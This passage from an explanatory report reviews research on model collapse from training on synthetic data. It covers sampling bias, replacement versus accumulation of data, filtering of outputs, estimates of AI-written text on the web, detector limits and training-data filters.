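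Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the original model, as the theory predicts, but also some text that the original model would almost never have produced. Resampling alone can lose items but cannot add new ones, so the other two kinds of error must have contributed.

The experiment is a small-scale demonstration. Later generations started from a model already fine-tuned on the real text, which probably limited the damage. But Shumailov and colleagues probably increased the damage by generating text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the most probable. Their theory instead assumes random draws from the model.

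*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared ways of generating text over a similar chain of models. Beam search and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, caused the worst collapse. In one chain with beam search, perplexity rose from about 29 to 78 between generations 0 and 9. With random sampling, the models degraded more slowly and more steadily.

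### Choosing quality over variety

Developers usually adjust a model's sampling to favour probable outputs, or pick out the best ones, because random samples contain too many odd or ugly examples. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied how these practices affect a chain of image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

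They expressed the adjustment as a number λ between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the λ that Xie and Hu use for the synthetic share. At λ = 1, the model draws unbiased samples, and at λ = 0 it produces only its most typical outputs. For a bell curve, each generation draws from a curve whose variance has been multiplied by λ. Even with unlimited samples, the variance remaining after t generations is therefore:

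λ^t × σ²

With λ = 0.7, only 17% of the variance remains after five generations. Sampling noise took 100 generations to do comparable damage, even with just 100 samples per generation. Its effect also shrinks as datasets grow, whereas that of biased sampling does not. For models trained on very large datasets, how a developer generates the text is therefore likely to matter much more than the number of samples.

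Alemohammad and colleagues trained two kinds of image model from scratch, one on photographs of faces and one on handwritten digits. They measured quality by how realistic the generated images were, and variety by how much of the range of real images they covered. When later generations trained only on synthetic data, sampled without bias, both measures fell within five generations. Faint cross-hatched marks in the first generated faces grew more visible with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

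With biased sampling, the images stayed realistic and the digits readable, but variety fell even faster. By the tenth generation, the model was drawing almost the same ten digits every time. A developer who checked only the quality of individual images would have missed this loss of variety.

The equivalent adjustments for language models are temperature and top-p. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable and rare ones rarer. Top-p sampling chooses from only the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability such as 90%. Both usually improve individual answers, but if those answers are used for training, the next model's training data will contain less of whatever was already rare.

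### Why a missing tail makes more data less useful

Losing rare content changes the scaling laws that link a model's error to the amount of training data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a simple model that memorises facts. The model answers a question correctly if the fact was in its training data and fails otherwise. The frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law, so the probability of the fact with rank i is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1.

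With T examples of human data, the error falls according to a power law:

error ≈ T^(−(β − 1)/β)

Each increase in data adds facts from further down the ranking, so the error keeps falling. A generator trained on T₀ examples, however, has seen only the facts down to a rank of about k = T₀^(1/β). It cannot write about the others, and a student that trains on its output has a different error:

error ≈ T^(−(β − 1)/β) + k^(−(β − 1))

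The new second term is the share of questions about facts that the generator never learned. It doesn't depend on T, so generating more text can't reduce it. If β = 1.5 and we ignore the constants, a generator trained on a million examples learns roughly the 10,000 most common facts. A student trained on a billion examples from that generator has an error of about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for a student trained on a billion human examples.

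Lowering the temperature has a milder effect, since it makes rare facts rarer without removing them. More data still helps, but more slowly.

Repeating the process adds another error term with each generation. If every generation uses T examples, the error after n generations is:

error ≈ (n + 1) × T^(−(β − 1)/β)

After five generations, the error is six times as large as it would be with human data. With β = 1.5, that is equivalent to keeping only one in 216 of the human examples. The model may do common tasks almost as well as before, but it loses most of the benefit of a larger dataset.

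Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare in random pairs, and the network normally learns new ones in sudden bursts as training continues. When it trained on another network's answers, some of those bursts never happened. With the tail of the data lost, the network failed to learn some of the rare divisors but still learned the frequent ones.

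"A Tale of Tails" reports fine-tuning Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model read the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the remaining 32, at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 90%. The next model trained on those endings. The first generation of synthetic text was still useful, but adding more of it helped less than adding more of the original text. The second generation was much less useful. The human-written openings probably kept later generations closer to ordinary language, while the sampling settings, which favor likely words, made rare words and phrasings disappear faster.

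### What a little human data does to the plateau

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues also replaced 2% of the synthetic Wikipedia endings with original ones, and the models degraded much less. In the memorising model, with any fixed share of human data, the error stays on a long plateau and then falls again once the mix contains about as many human examples as the generator was trained on. In the example above, a mix with 2% human data would reach that point at about 50 million examples, a million of them human. From then on, the error is about what the human examples alone would give.

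Synthetic data can still help a developer who has much less human data than the generator was trained on. It passes on the common facts the generator learned, until the student model has caught up. This fits the gains from synthetic text in the pretraining experiments, where the generator had usually trained on far more text than the student.

Developers could also collect the missing facts directly. In the memorising model, this works only if the new data starts with facts slightly rarer than those the generator has learned. If developers collect only the most obscure facts, the ones in between are still missing and the error stays on its plateau.

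Synthetic data causes more trouble with ordinary text than with facts that have one right answer, because a sentence can continue in many ways. A model trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text learns the mixture's probabilities, which differ from those of human text, so some error remains however large the dataset gets. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a regression problem, in which a model learns to predict numbers, and found that even one synthetic example in 1,000 could stop larger training sets from improving performance.

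### The assumption about old data

All these calculations of collapse assume that new data replaces most or all of the old data, which is why a lost item stays lost. Alemohammad and colleagues call the fully synthetic loop a worst case, and *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes it as not typical of real applications. Developers normally still have their old web crawls and books, and many filter their generators' output.

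Some of the founding experiments kept real data in the training set. Keeping 10% of the original text nearly prevented the damage in OPT-125m. But when Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the original photographs of faces and added a growing pool of synthetic ones, quality and variety still declined, though more slowly. Later work, including *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that synthetic data replaces real data and lets both accumulate.

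## Does collapse still happen when human data is kept or outputs are checked?

Keeping the original human data prevents runaway decline in most experiments, but it doesn't make the added synthetic text as useful as new human text. When outputs are checked before training, the model trained on them can even outperform the model that generated them. Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because some ask whether errors keep growing and others ask whether more data still helps.

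### Replacing old data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by giving each of d inputs a weight. The first model learns its weights from T human examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then generates new answers for the same T examples, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. After n generations, the test error is:

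- replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The fraction σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the first model's error. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount again. Under accumulation, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as far as it would under replacement. The error depends on the square of that movement, so generation i adds 1/i² times the first model's error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations are trained.

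Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered models that discard the old data but train on a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The error at generation n is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so it grows slowly but without limit.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Accumulation |
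|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No end | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's. When data accumulates, the human share falls to a tenth by the tenth generation and 1% by the hundredth. The error stays bounded even though the human share falls towards zero.

The error would also stay bounded if the synthetic datasets grew fast enough from one generation to the next. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) derive a bound for a simple language model. It implies that if each model generates twice as much text as the one before, the error stays below twice the first model's, even without the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* adds that the datasets must grow even faster if the training method is biased.

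### Tests on language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The first models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus everything generated so far.

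Over five generations, replacing the data raised every model's test loss, while accumulating it kept the loss level or slightly lowered it. Replacing the data did more damage at a low sampling temperature, but accumulating it still prevented the damage. By the eighth generation of replacement, the largest model generated phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

These runs are an easy test because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic, and its simple vocabulary left few rare words to lose. But in the same paper's image experiments, the test error of models trained on human faces rose slowly even under accumulation, and the generated faces kept broad features but lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier image experiment, on a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

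Full accumulation requires ever longer training runs. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tried it in five settings, including pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off, though nobody has proved that it must.

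Kazdan and colleagues found an exact result for the bell curve under full accumulation. With 100 numbers per generation, accumulation keeps more than 98% of the expected variance however many generations follow, whereas replacement keeps about 37% after 100 generations.

They also found that both the number of human examples and their share matter. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 on mixtures of human and synthetic answers. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss. With more human examples, synthetic data almost always raised it. In some cases, a purely human set beat a mixture that contained ten times as many human examples. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so the 1,024 figure does not carry over to pretraining.

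### Why a small synthetic share can stop progress

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues study a single model whose training set grows while the synthetic share stays fixed. For linear regression on a large set of N examples, they find:

error ≈ σ²d / N + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the rule that generates the synthetic answers differs from the true rule. More data shrinks σ²d / N but does not change p²c², so the error eventually stops falling.

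Suppose σ² and c² both equal 1 and the model has 1,000 inputs.

| Synthetic share | Lowest possible error | Examples at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1 billion |

The October 2024 preprint gives 1% as an example of a share of synthetic data that seems harmlessly small, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites it for a figure of 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share eventually stops the error from falling, but a small share does so only when the error is already tiny.

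The result depends on c² staying the same as the dataset grows. If the generator is good, c² is small and the floor is low. The result also depends on defining synthetic data very broadly, as any training data that follows a different distribution from the test data. A human-written web page in an unusual style would count.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, again with simple stories written by another model. Moderate amounts of synthetic data delayed the improvement from longer training. The loss did not reach a plateau, though they expect it would with enough data. They also trained models of three sizes on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but worse beyond about 30 billion.

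In their own pretraining runs, however, Kang and colleagues found that mixing in rephrased text lowered the loss, which they cite as evidence that synthetic data need not make a model worse.

### How both results can be true

The two groups can agree on the regression formulas and still disagree about collapse because they define it differently. Under these formulas, after ten generations of accumulation, the model has trained on 10T examples and has 1.55 times the first model's error. A model trained on 10T human examples would have about a tenth of the first model's error. The nine synthetic batches therefore did limited damage but brought none of the improvement that human data would have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error stays bounded, but it is collapse by the standard of *Strong Model Collapse* because more data did not help.

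Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, sometimes several in one paper. Five of these definitions are enough to show that whether collapse happens depends on which one is used.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | yes | no |
| Error rises at all | yes | yes in regression, no in the TinyStories runs |
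| Variety falls to nothing | yes | no, if sampling is unbiased |
| More data stops helping | yes | yes in regression |
| Rare content disappears | yes | mostly untested |

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept their original photographs and added synthetic ones, their image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted the rise as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the model had avoided collapse because its error stopped rising.

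Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or endless rise in error is unlikely in real pretraining, though they think scaling laws may change. They do expect models to lose some rare content, which is the problem that average loss is worst at detecting, but they don't know how much will be lost or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote both accumulation papers, so this is not an independent assessment of them.

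### What new human data adds

Accumulation reuses the same human data forever. Bakshi and Chakraborty study what happens when each generation also gets some new human text. Their language model is very simple: for a given context, it estimates how often each possible next token occurs. If a share a of the training data is new human text and the rest comes from the previous model, then for a large training set:

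error now ≈ sampling error + (1 − a)² × previous error

The synthetic share is 1 − a, so this formula has the same form as the one in *Strong Model Collapse*, except that the previous model's error replaces the fixed mismatch c². If half the data is new human text, only a quarter of the previous model's error carries over.

When every generation trains on n tokens, the error settles at:

first model's error / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − a)²]

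For large n, this error is about 1.3 times the first model's when half the data is new human data, 5.3 times when 10% is, and 50 times when 1% is. With no new human data, it is n times the first model's, the same as for a model that always generates the same token. Adding an average of one new human token per generation would reduce that to about a third. A very small amount of human data is therefore enough to prevent total collapse, but not nearly enough to produce a good model.

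If the training set also grows from one generation to the next, the error can fall to zero, because each generator is better than the last, which reduces the mismatch. This works even if the human share slowly falls. For example, the share can shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the generation number, if the dataset grows in proportion to t².

Without new human data, the error in this model never falls below that of the first generation. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a more general result. If the new data depends on the truth only through the old data, then for any training method that uses the new data, some method that uses only the old data does at least as well. Developers may not know that method or be able to use it in practice, so the proof is consistent with the gains that Yang and colleagues got when a model wrote new documents from its own training set.

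Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a GPT-2-style model repeatedly on film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity rose catastrophically when the model trained on synthetic plots alone, but neither improved nor got much worse when synthetic plots were added to the earlier data. Perplexity fell in one of the two runs that added new human plots each round, but the paper contradicts itself about which one, so the experiment is weak evidence on how much new human text a model needs.

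Developers can also raise the human share by filtering out synthetic text with a detector. If half of a dataset is human, and the detector wrongly rejects 10% of human texts and wrongly accepts 20% of synthetic ones, the filtered set is 82% human. Detection gets harder as generated text becomes more like human text, until even the best possible detector does no better than chance. By then, though, synthetic text would do little harm in this model, because its distribution would be almost the same as that of human text.

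### Checking outputs

A model can often generate a good answer but fail to rank it highest. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard problem in linear algebra. With the simplest method of generation, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. When it generated 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%.

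An outside checker can find the good answers, and it need not be perfect. Suppose a generator is wrong with probability p, and a checker keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Among the answers that remain, correct ones outnumber wrong ones if:

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, or equivalently p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for problems with two possible answers and unlimited data, a model trained on unchecked synthetic answers learns the correct rule if fewer than 50% of them are wrong, and the exact opposite rule if more than 50% are. A checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises this limit to 75% wrong before checking.

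Real tasks show a more gradual change. Feng and colleagues trained new networks on up to 10 million eigenvalue problems that an earlier network had answered. Without checking, the new network was worse than the earlier one, even with 10 million answers, 50 times as many examples as the earlier network had trained on. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network did as well as the earlier one when the checker accepted every good answer and roughly half of the bad ones.

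They then had Llama 2 summarise news articles, after fine-tuning it on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. They compared three ways to select from its output:

- **Comparison with the professional summaries** worked best. Training on the best eighth of the synthetic summaries beat training on all the professional ones.
- **Llama 2's own probabilities** also selected a set that produced a better model than the original. Part of the gain probably came from articles that the original had not seen.
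- **Llama 3's probabilities** worked no better than random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries.

The method that succeeded with professional summaries uses a human answer for every article, which helps explain its success. Checking helps by adding outside information, which can also come from running code or verifying a proof. Essays and stories have no equally reliable test. With a weak checker, more data can hurt. In one simulation, a student model did best with around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more.

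Checking outputs also cannot restore what the generator never produces, because a filter only removes text. If the filter scores typical answers higher, it will remove rare but correct answers along with the mistakes.

Changing how a model learns from synthetic data can also delay collapse. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that introduces a loss called truncated cross-entropy. Ordinary training keeps rewarding a model for tokens it already predicts with confidence, which strengthens the most common patterns. The new loss gives those tokens less weight, so more of the training goes into harder and rarer material. Models trained this way tolerated a synthetic share more than 2.3 times as high before showing signs of collapse. The method does not prevent collapse, and it cannot restore content missing from the data.

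### When models learn from one another

The web contains text from many models, so a new model rarely learns only from its own predecessor. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied developers who share some human data, keep some private, and publish synthetic text that they all later train on.

In one experiment, three copies of OPT-350m, a small Meta model, were fine-tuned on different sets of questions, two on science and one on school mathematics. Over 15 further generations, each model trained on a mixture of its own original data, public books and the output of all three models.

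When half of the data was synthetic, each model got better at the other models' subjects. In one comparison, a model's loss on another model's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model that specialized in that task. The models also became more alike. As the synthetic share approached 100%, errors rose again.

The improvement is consistent with the proof that synthetic data adds nothing new, because one model's output carried information from human data that the other models had not been trained on. For regression, Vu and colleagues calculate that small to moderate amounts of shared synthetic data help every developer, and help most when the private datasets are large and varied. But if every model learns from the same pool, the models become more alike, and users get less variety by switching between them.

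A model trained entirely on synthetic text need not collapse if the model generating that text is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents models as points in a network, with arrows showing which model supplies data to which. A model collapses if a path of arrows leads to it from a model that gets no data from a stable source. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output but remains stable because the generator draws only on stable sources. This helps explain why distilling once from a finished model can work well, while a closed loop fails.

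### Which case does real pretraining resemble?

Real pretraining looks most like accumulation with a limit on the size of each training run. Vu and colleagues base this conclusion on the published data sources of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, whose developers reused older collections and added newer web text. Developers have also raised the limit over time, with Meta going from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Companies have published much less about their data since 2023, so there is little evidence for recent commercial models.

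Developers keep their old data, so strict replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous generation's output, describes pretraining poorly. The closest real equivalent is training on synthetic text alone. Pleias did this, but it started from Wikipedia articles instead of an earlier generation's output.

Most of the theory leaves out three things that should make real pretraining safer:

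- **Filtering.** Developers discard much of the worst text, while most of these experiments kept everything the model generated.
- **Better generators.** The theory usually has each model learn from a predecessor of the same kind. Developers can switch to a stronger generator, give it source documents, or let it run code, all of which reduce the mismatch with human text or with the truth.
- **New human data.** People keep writing, and the accumulation experiments gave later generations none of it. Bakshi and Chakraborty's results suggest that this omission matters most, because new human data allows improvement where old data only limits the damage.

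Most of the proofs also assume unbiased sampling, but developers usually favour typical outputs, which makes collapse more likely. Accumulating data then slows the loss of variety but doesn't stop it.

In the bell-curve example, suppose that samples are unlimited but each generator's output has only 70% of the variance of the data it learned from. If each new batch replaces the earlier data, the tenth model keeps 4% of the original variance. If equal batches accumulate instead, the tenth model keeps 55% and the hundredth about 28%, and the figure continues to fall as the human share shrinks. If human data always makes up half of the mix, the variance levels off at 77% of the original.

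By their developers' counts, the largest open models are near this last case, with 40% to 45% synthetic data.

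## How much machine-written text reaches models through the web, and has it harmed them?

Developers decide how much synthetic text to generate, but they have less control over the machine-written pages in a web crawl. A study by the Pew Research Center in the US, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of English web pages in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

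The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, beginning in January 2021. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researchers counted every page that scored at least 0.2.

### Why the two figures differ

A new snapshot contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that a 2023 snapshot held versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. These old pages lower the 10% figure but aren't counted in the 35% figure.

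The 35% figure covers only new pages with a publication date in their code, and only 10% to 15% of pages have one. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that these pages are not a random sample. News sites and blogs, for example, probably date their pages more often than online shops do.

Both figures could hold for the whole snapshot only if about a quarter of its pages were newer than ChatGPT. If 35% of those newer pages contained AI text, they would make up about 9% of the snapshot, and false alarms on older pages would explain most of the remaining 1%. If more than a quarter of the pages are newer, the undated ones must contain less AI text than the dated ones.

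The share also varies by type of site. In early 2026 it was 9.4% on .com domains, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. The .gov figure is weak evidence of any increase, because it comes from about five pages out of 669 and the detector already flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of .gov pages in 2021.

### Other ways of counting

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. Their estimate for English pages alone is 33%, more than three times the Pew figure, although both teams relied mainly on Open Pangram.

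One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Open Pangram detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in their tests. Correcting Pew's 10% for that detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises it to about 13%, which closes only a small part of the gap. The choice of text probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and excluded pages where it was shorter than 500 characters, whereas the Pew team gave the detector all the body text.

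Other researchers counted only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, and took the earliest saved copy of each. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each.

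| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages, at least partly AI-written or substantially edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | the same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in all languages, AI-generated or AI-edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | mid-2025 | 35% |
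| Graphite | new English articles, mainly AI-generated | early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | new English websites, mostly AI-generated | January–July 2026 | 21% |

The agreement between the two 35% figures may be partly coincidence, because they are a year apart and come from different kinds of sample.

Graphite's estimate of the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed close to 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 8.1 afterwards. These findings are compatible because, if half of new articles are AI-generated, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages join and replace old ones. The two measures may also differ because articles are only one kind of page.

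All of these figures are far below an estimate in a 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. They are also shares of pages or sites, whereas training mixes are measured in tokens.

### What detectors get wrong

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most text is human-written. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. A detector that catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flags. They reduced their detector's false-alarm rate to 0.12% by judging 15 pages together.

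Detectors can also miss text written by newer models. Binoculars, the open detector that He and Govindan used, looks for text that is unusually predictable to language models. It worked well on websites generated in 2025, but missed every test site that they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. This may explain why the share of new sites they classified as mostly machine-written fell from 25% in early 2025 to 21% in early 2026. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test correctly, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000.

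The correction that Visokay and colleagues used also has limits, so their published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. They estimated false alarms from crawls made before 2022, when almost any page flagged as AI-written had to be a mistake, but they had no labelled AI pages from the web to measure how much AI text the detectors missed. On other test collections, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English. Their second detector, Binoculars, did little better than chance on real web pages.

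A more basic problem is deciding what counts as AI text. A person might have a chatbot correct the grammar of a finished article, expand some notes or write a whole article from a title. Pew's threshold is meant to catch substantial editing, while He and Govindan tried to exclude text that a person wrote and a model polished. Graphite tested its detectors on fully generated articles, but not on generated drafts that a person had edited.

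As training data, a human-written page edited by AI is like a rephrased document, while a page AI writes from a title is more like a textbook generated from a keyword. Two versions of the web with the same share of AI text could therefore differ greatly in how much human knowledge they contain.

### How the web's text has changed

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about AI text, using monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. They asked US adults whether they held each belief, then checked whether the web had changed in the way the belief described as the share of AI text rose.

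| Belief | Respondents who agreed | Supported by the web data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming less diverse | 61% | yes |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | 72% | yes |
| Factual errors are becoming more common | 75% | no significant link |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 70% | no significant link |
| Text is longer but contains less | 61% | no significant link |
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | 83% | no significant link |

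To measure diversity, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages. Both similarity scores were still low, at 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages on a scale where 1 means identical, so the AI pages covered a wide range of subjects. AI pages also scored about twice as high on average for positive tone, at 0.70 compared with 0.34.

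The monthly correlations are weaker evidence than these direct comparisons. The AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with it. With only 33 months of data, the study could also have missed real effects. To assess accuracy, people checked up to five claims that a model had extracted from each page, and they found no increase in false claims.

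The measure of style was crude, because it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific writing habits. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common. Training data from recent crawls will contain more of these habits, whether people or models wrote the pages.

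### What survives the filters

Developers discard much of a crawl before training, but their simplest filters are poor at catching machine-written text. FineWeb is an open collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe three of its rules, which remove pages where:

- no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of the characters are in repeated lines
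- at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters.

These three rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test. They are good at removing menus and broken pages, but a tidy chatbot article passes all of them.

Some nonsense also gets through the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Two crawls had captured 36 of these pages, and one of the pages ended up in FineWeb. That page contained a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

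Before looking for AI text, He and Govindan applied the quality filter from Dolma, another open training collection. Every mostly machine-written website they found had at least 15 pages that passed the filter.

More selective filters use a trained classifier to score quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small model to predict the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. This discarded 92% of FineWeb. The classifier favoured pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. Such a filter could reduce the share of AI-written text by removing commercial pages, or increase it by favouring the explanatory style that chatbots use.

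The classifier used to filter the DCLM web collection may favour AI text for a more direct reason. Its developers used model-generated answers to instructions as examples of good text and raw web pages as examples of bad text, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that the good examples also included popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It also describes another classifier whose examples of good text were partly synthetic.

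Such classifiers might learn to treat chatbot prose as good writing, but direct evidence is scarce. The closest comparison comes from search engines. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) found that search models tend to rank machine rewrites highly because the wording is more predictable. Testing training filters the same way would require comparing the scores they give to human pages and to machine rewrites of those pages.

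### Newer crawls against older ones

Few published experiments compare models trained on newer and older crawls. Hugging Face's online article *FineWeb* describes a large one. The team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model, and averaged their benchmark scores.

Models trained on the most recent crawls did well, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common in those crawls. The Hugging Face team concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

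The experiment is weak evidence about today's web because it ends in early 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7% of .com pages contained AI text then, compared with 29.5% in August 2026. The newer crawls also differed from the older ones in ways other than AI text. For example, some websites had started blocking AI crawlers, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) shows that such blocking is uneven across the web. Scores also varied a lot between crawls from before ChatGPT, and the experimenters could not explain why.

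A better experiment would take a single recent crawl, replace the pages that a good detector flags with human-written pages on the same subjects, and train otherwise identical models on the original and altered versions. Researchers would also need to check for leaked test questions, because some quality filters increase their share of the training data, according to *Gaperon* (2025).

### Could models be losing something unnoticed?

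Deployed models have continued to improve at mathematics, programming and science while AI text has spread across the web. If that text had caused a severe, general decline, developers would have noticed it. A milder effect is also more likely because most web text is still written by people and developers keep their older crawls. The experiments on accumulation suggest that keeping older data prevents runaway decline.

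But the gains show only that improvements outweighed any harm. Developers have added compute, improved their methods and generated synthetic data on purpose, so nobody knows how good the same models would have been with less machine-written text in the crawl.

Average scores can hide the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's questions concern obscure facts, and a new model misses half of the ones its predecessor answered correctly. Its overall score drops by at most half a percentage point, which a small improvement on common questions can more than offset.

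AI text may also do the most damage to the web's coverage of obscure facts. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected websites, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most central ones. The least-connected sites include those of local organisations, small businesses and individuals, which probably contain many details that appear nowhere else. If their owners replace these details with generic text, later crawls will contain fewer of them, however well developers filter the data.

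Most benchmarks also miss a loss of variety, because their questions have one correct answer. A model that gives every user the same sound plan for an essay can score as well as one that suggests many different plans. Even if users noticed less variety, machine-written web text might not be the cause, since post-training can also narrow a model's answers. Developers could separate the two effects by testing each new model before post-training, using the same questions about rare facts each time and measuring how much its answers to open questions vary.

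## What does a student model visibly inherit from its teacher?

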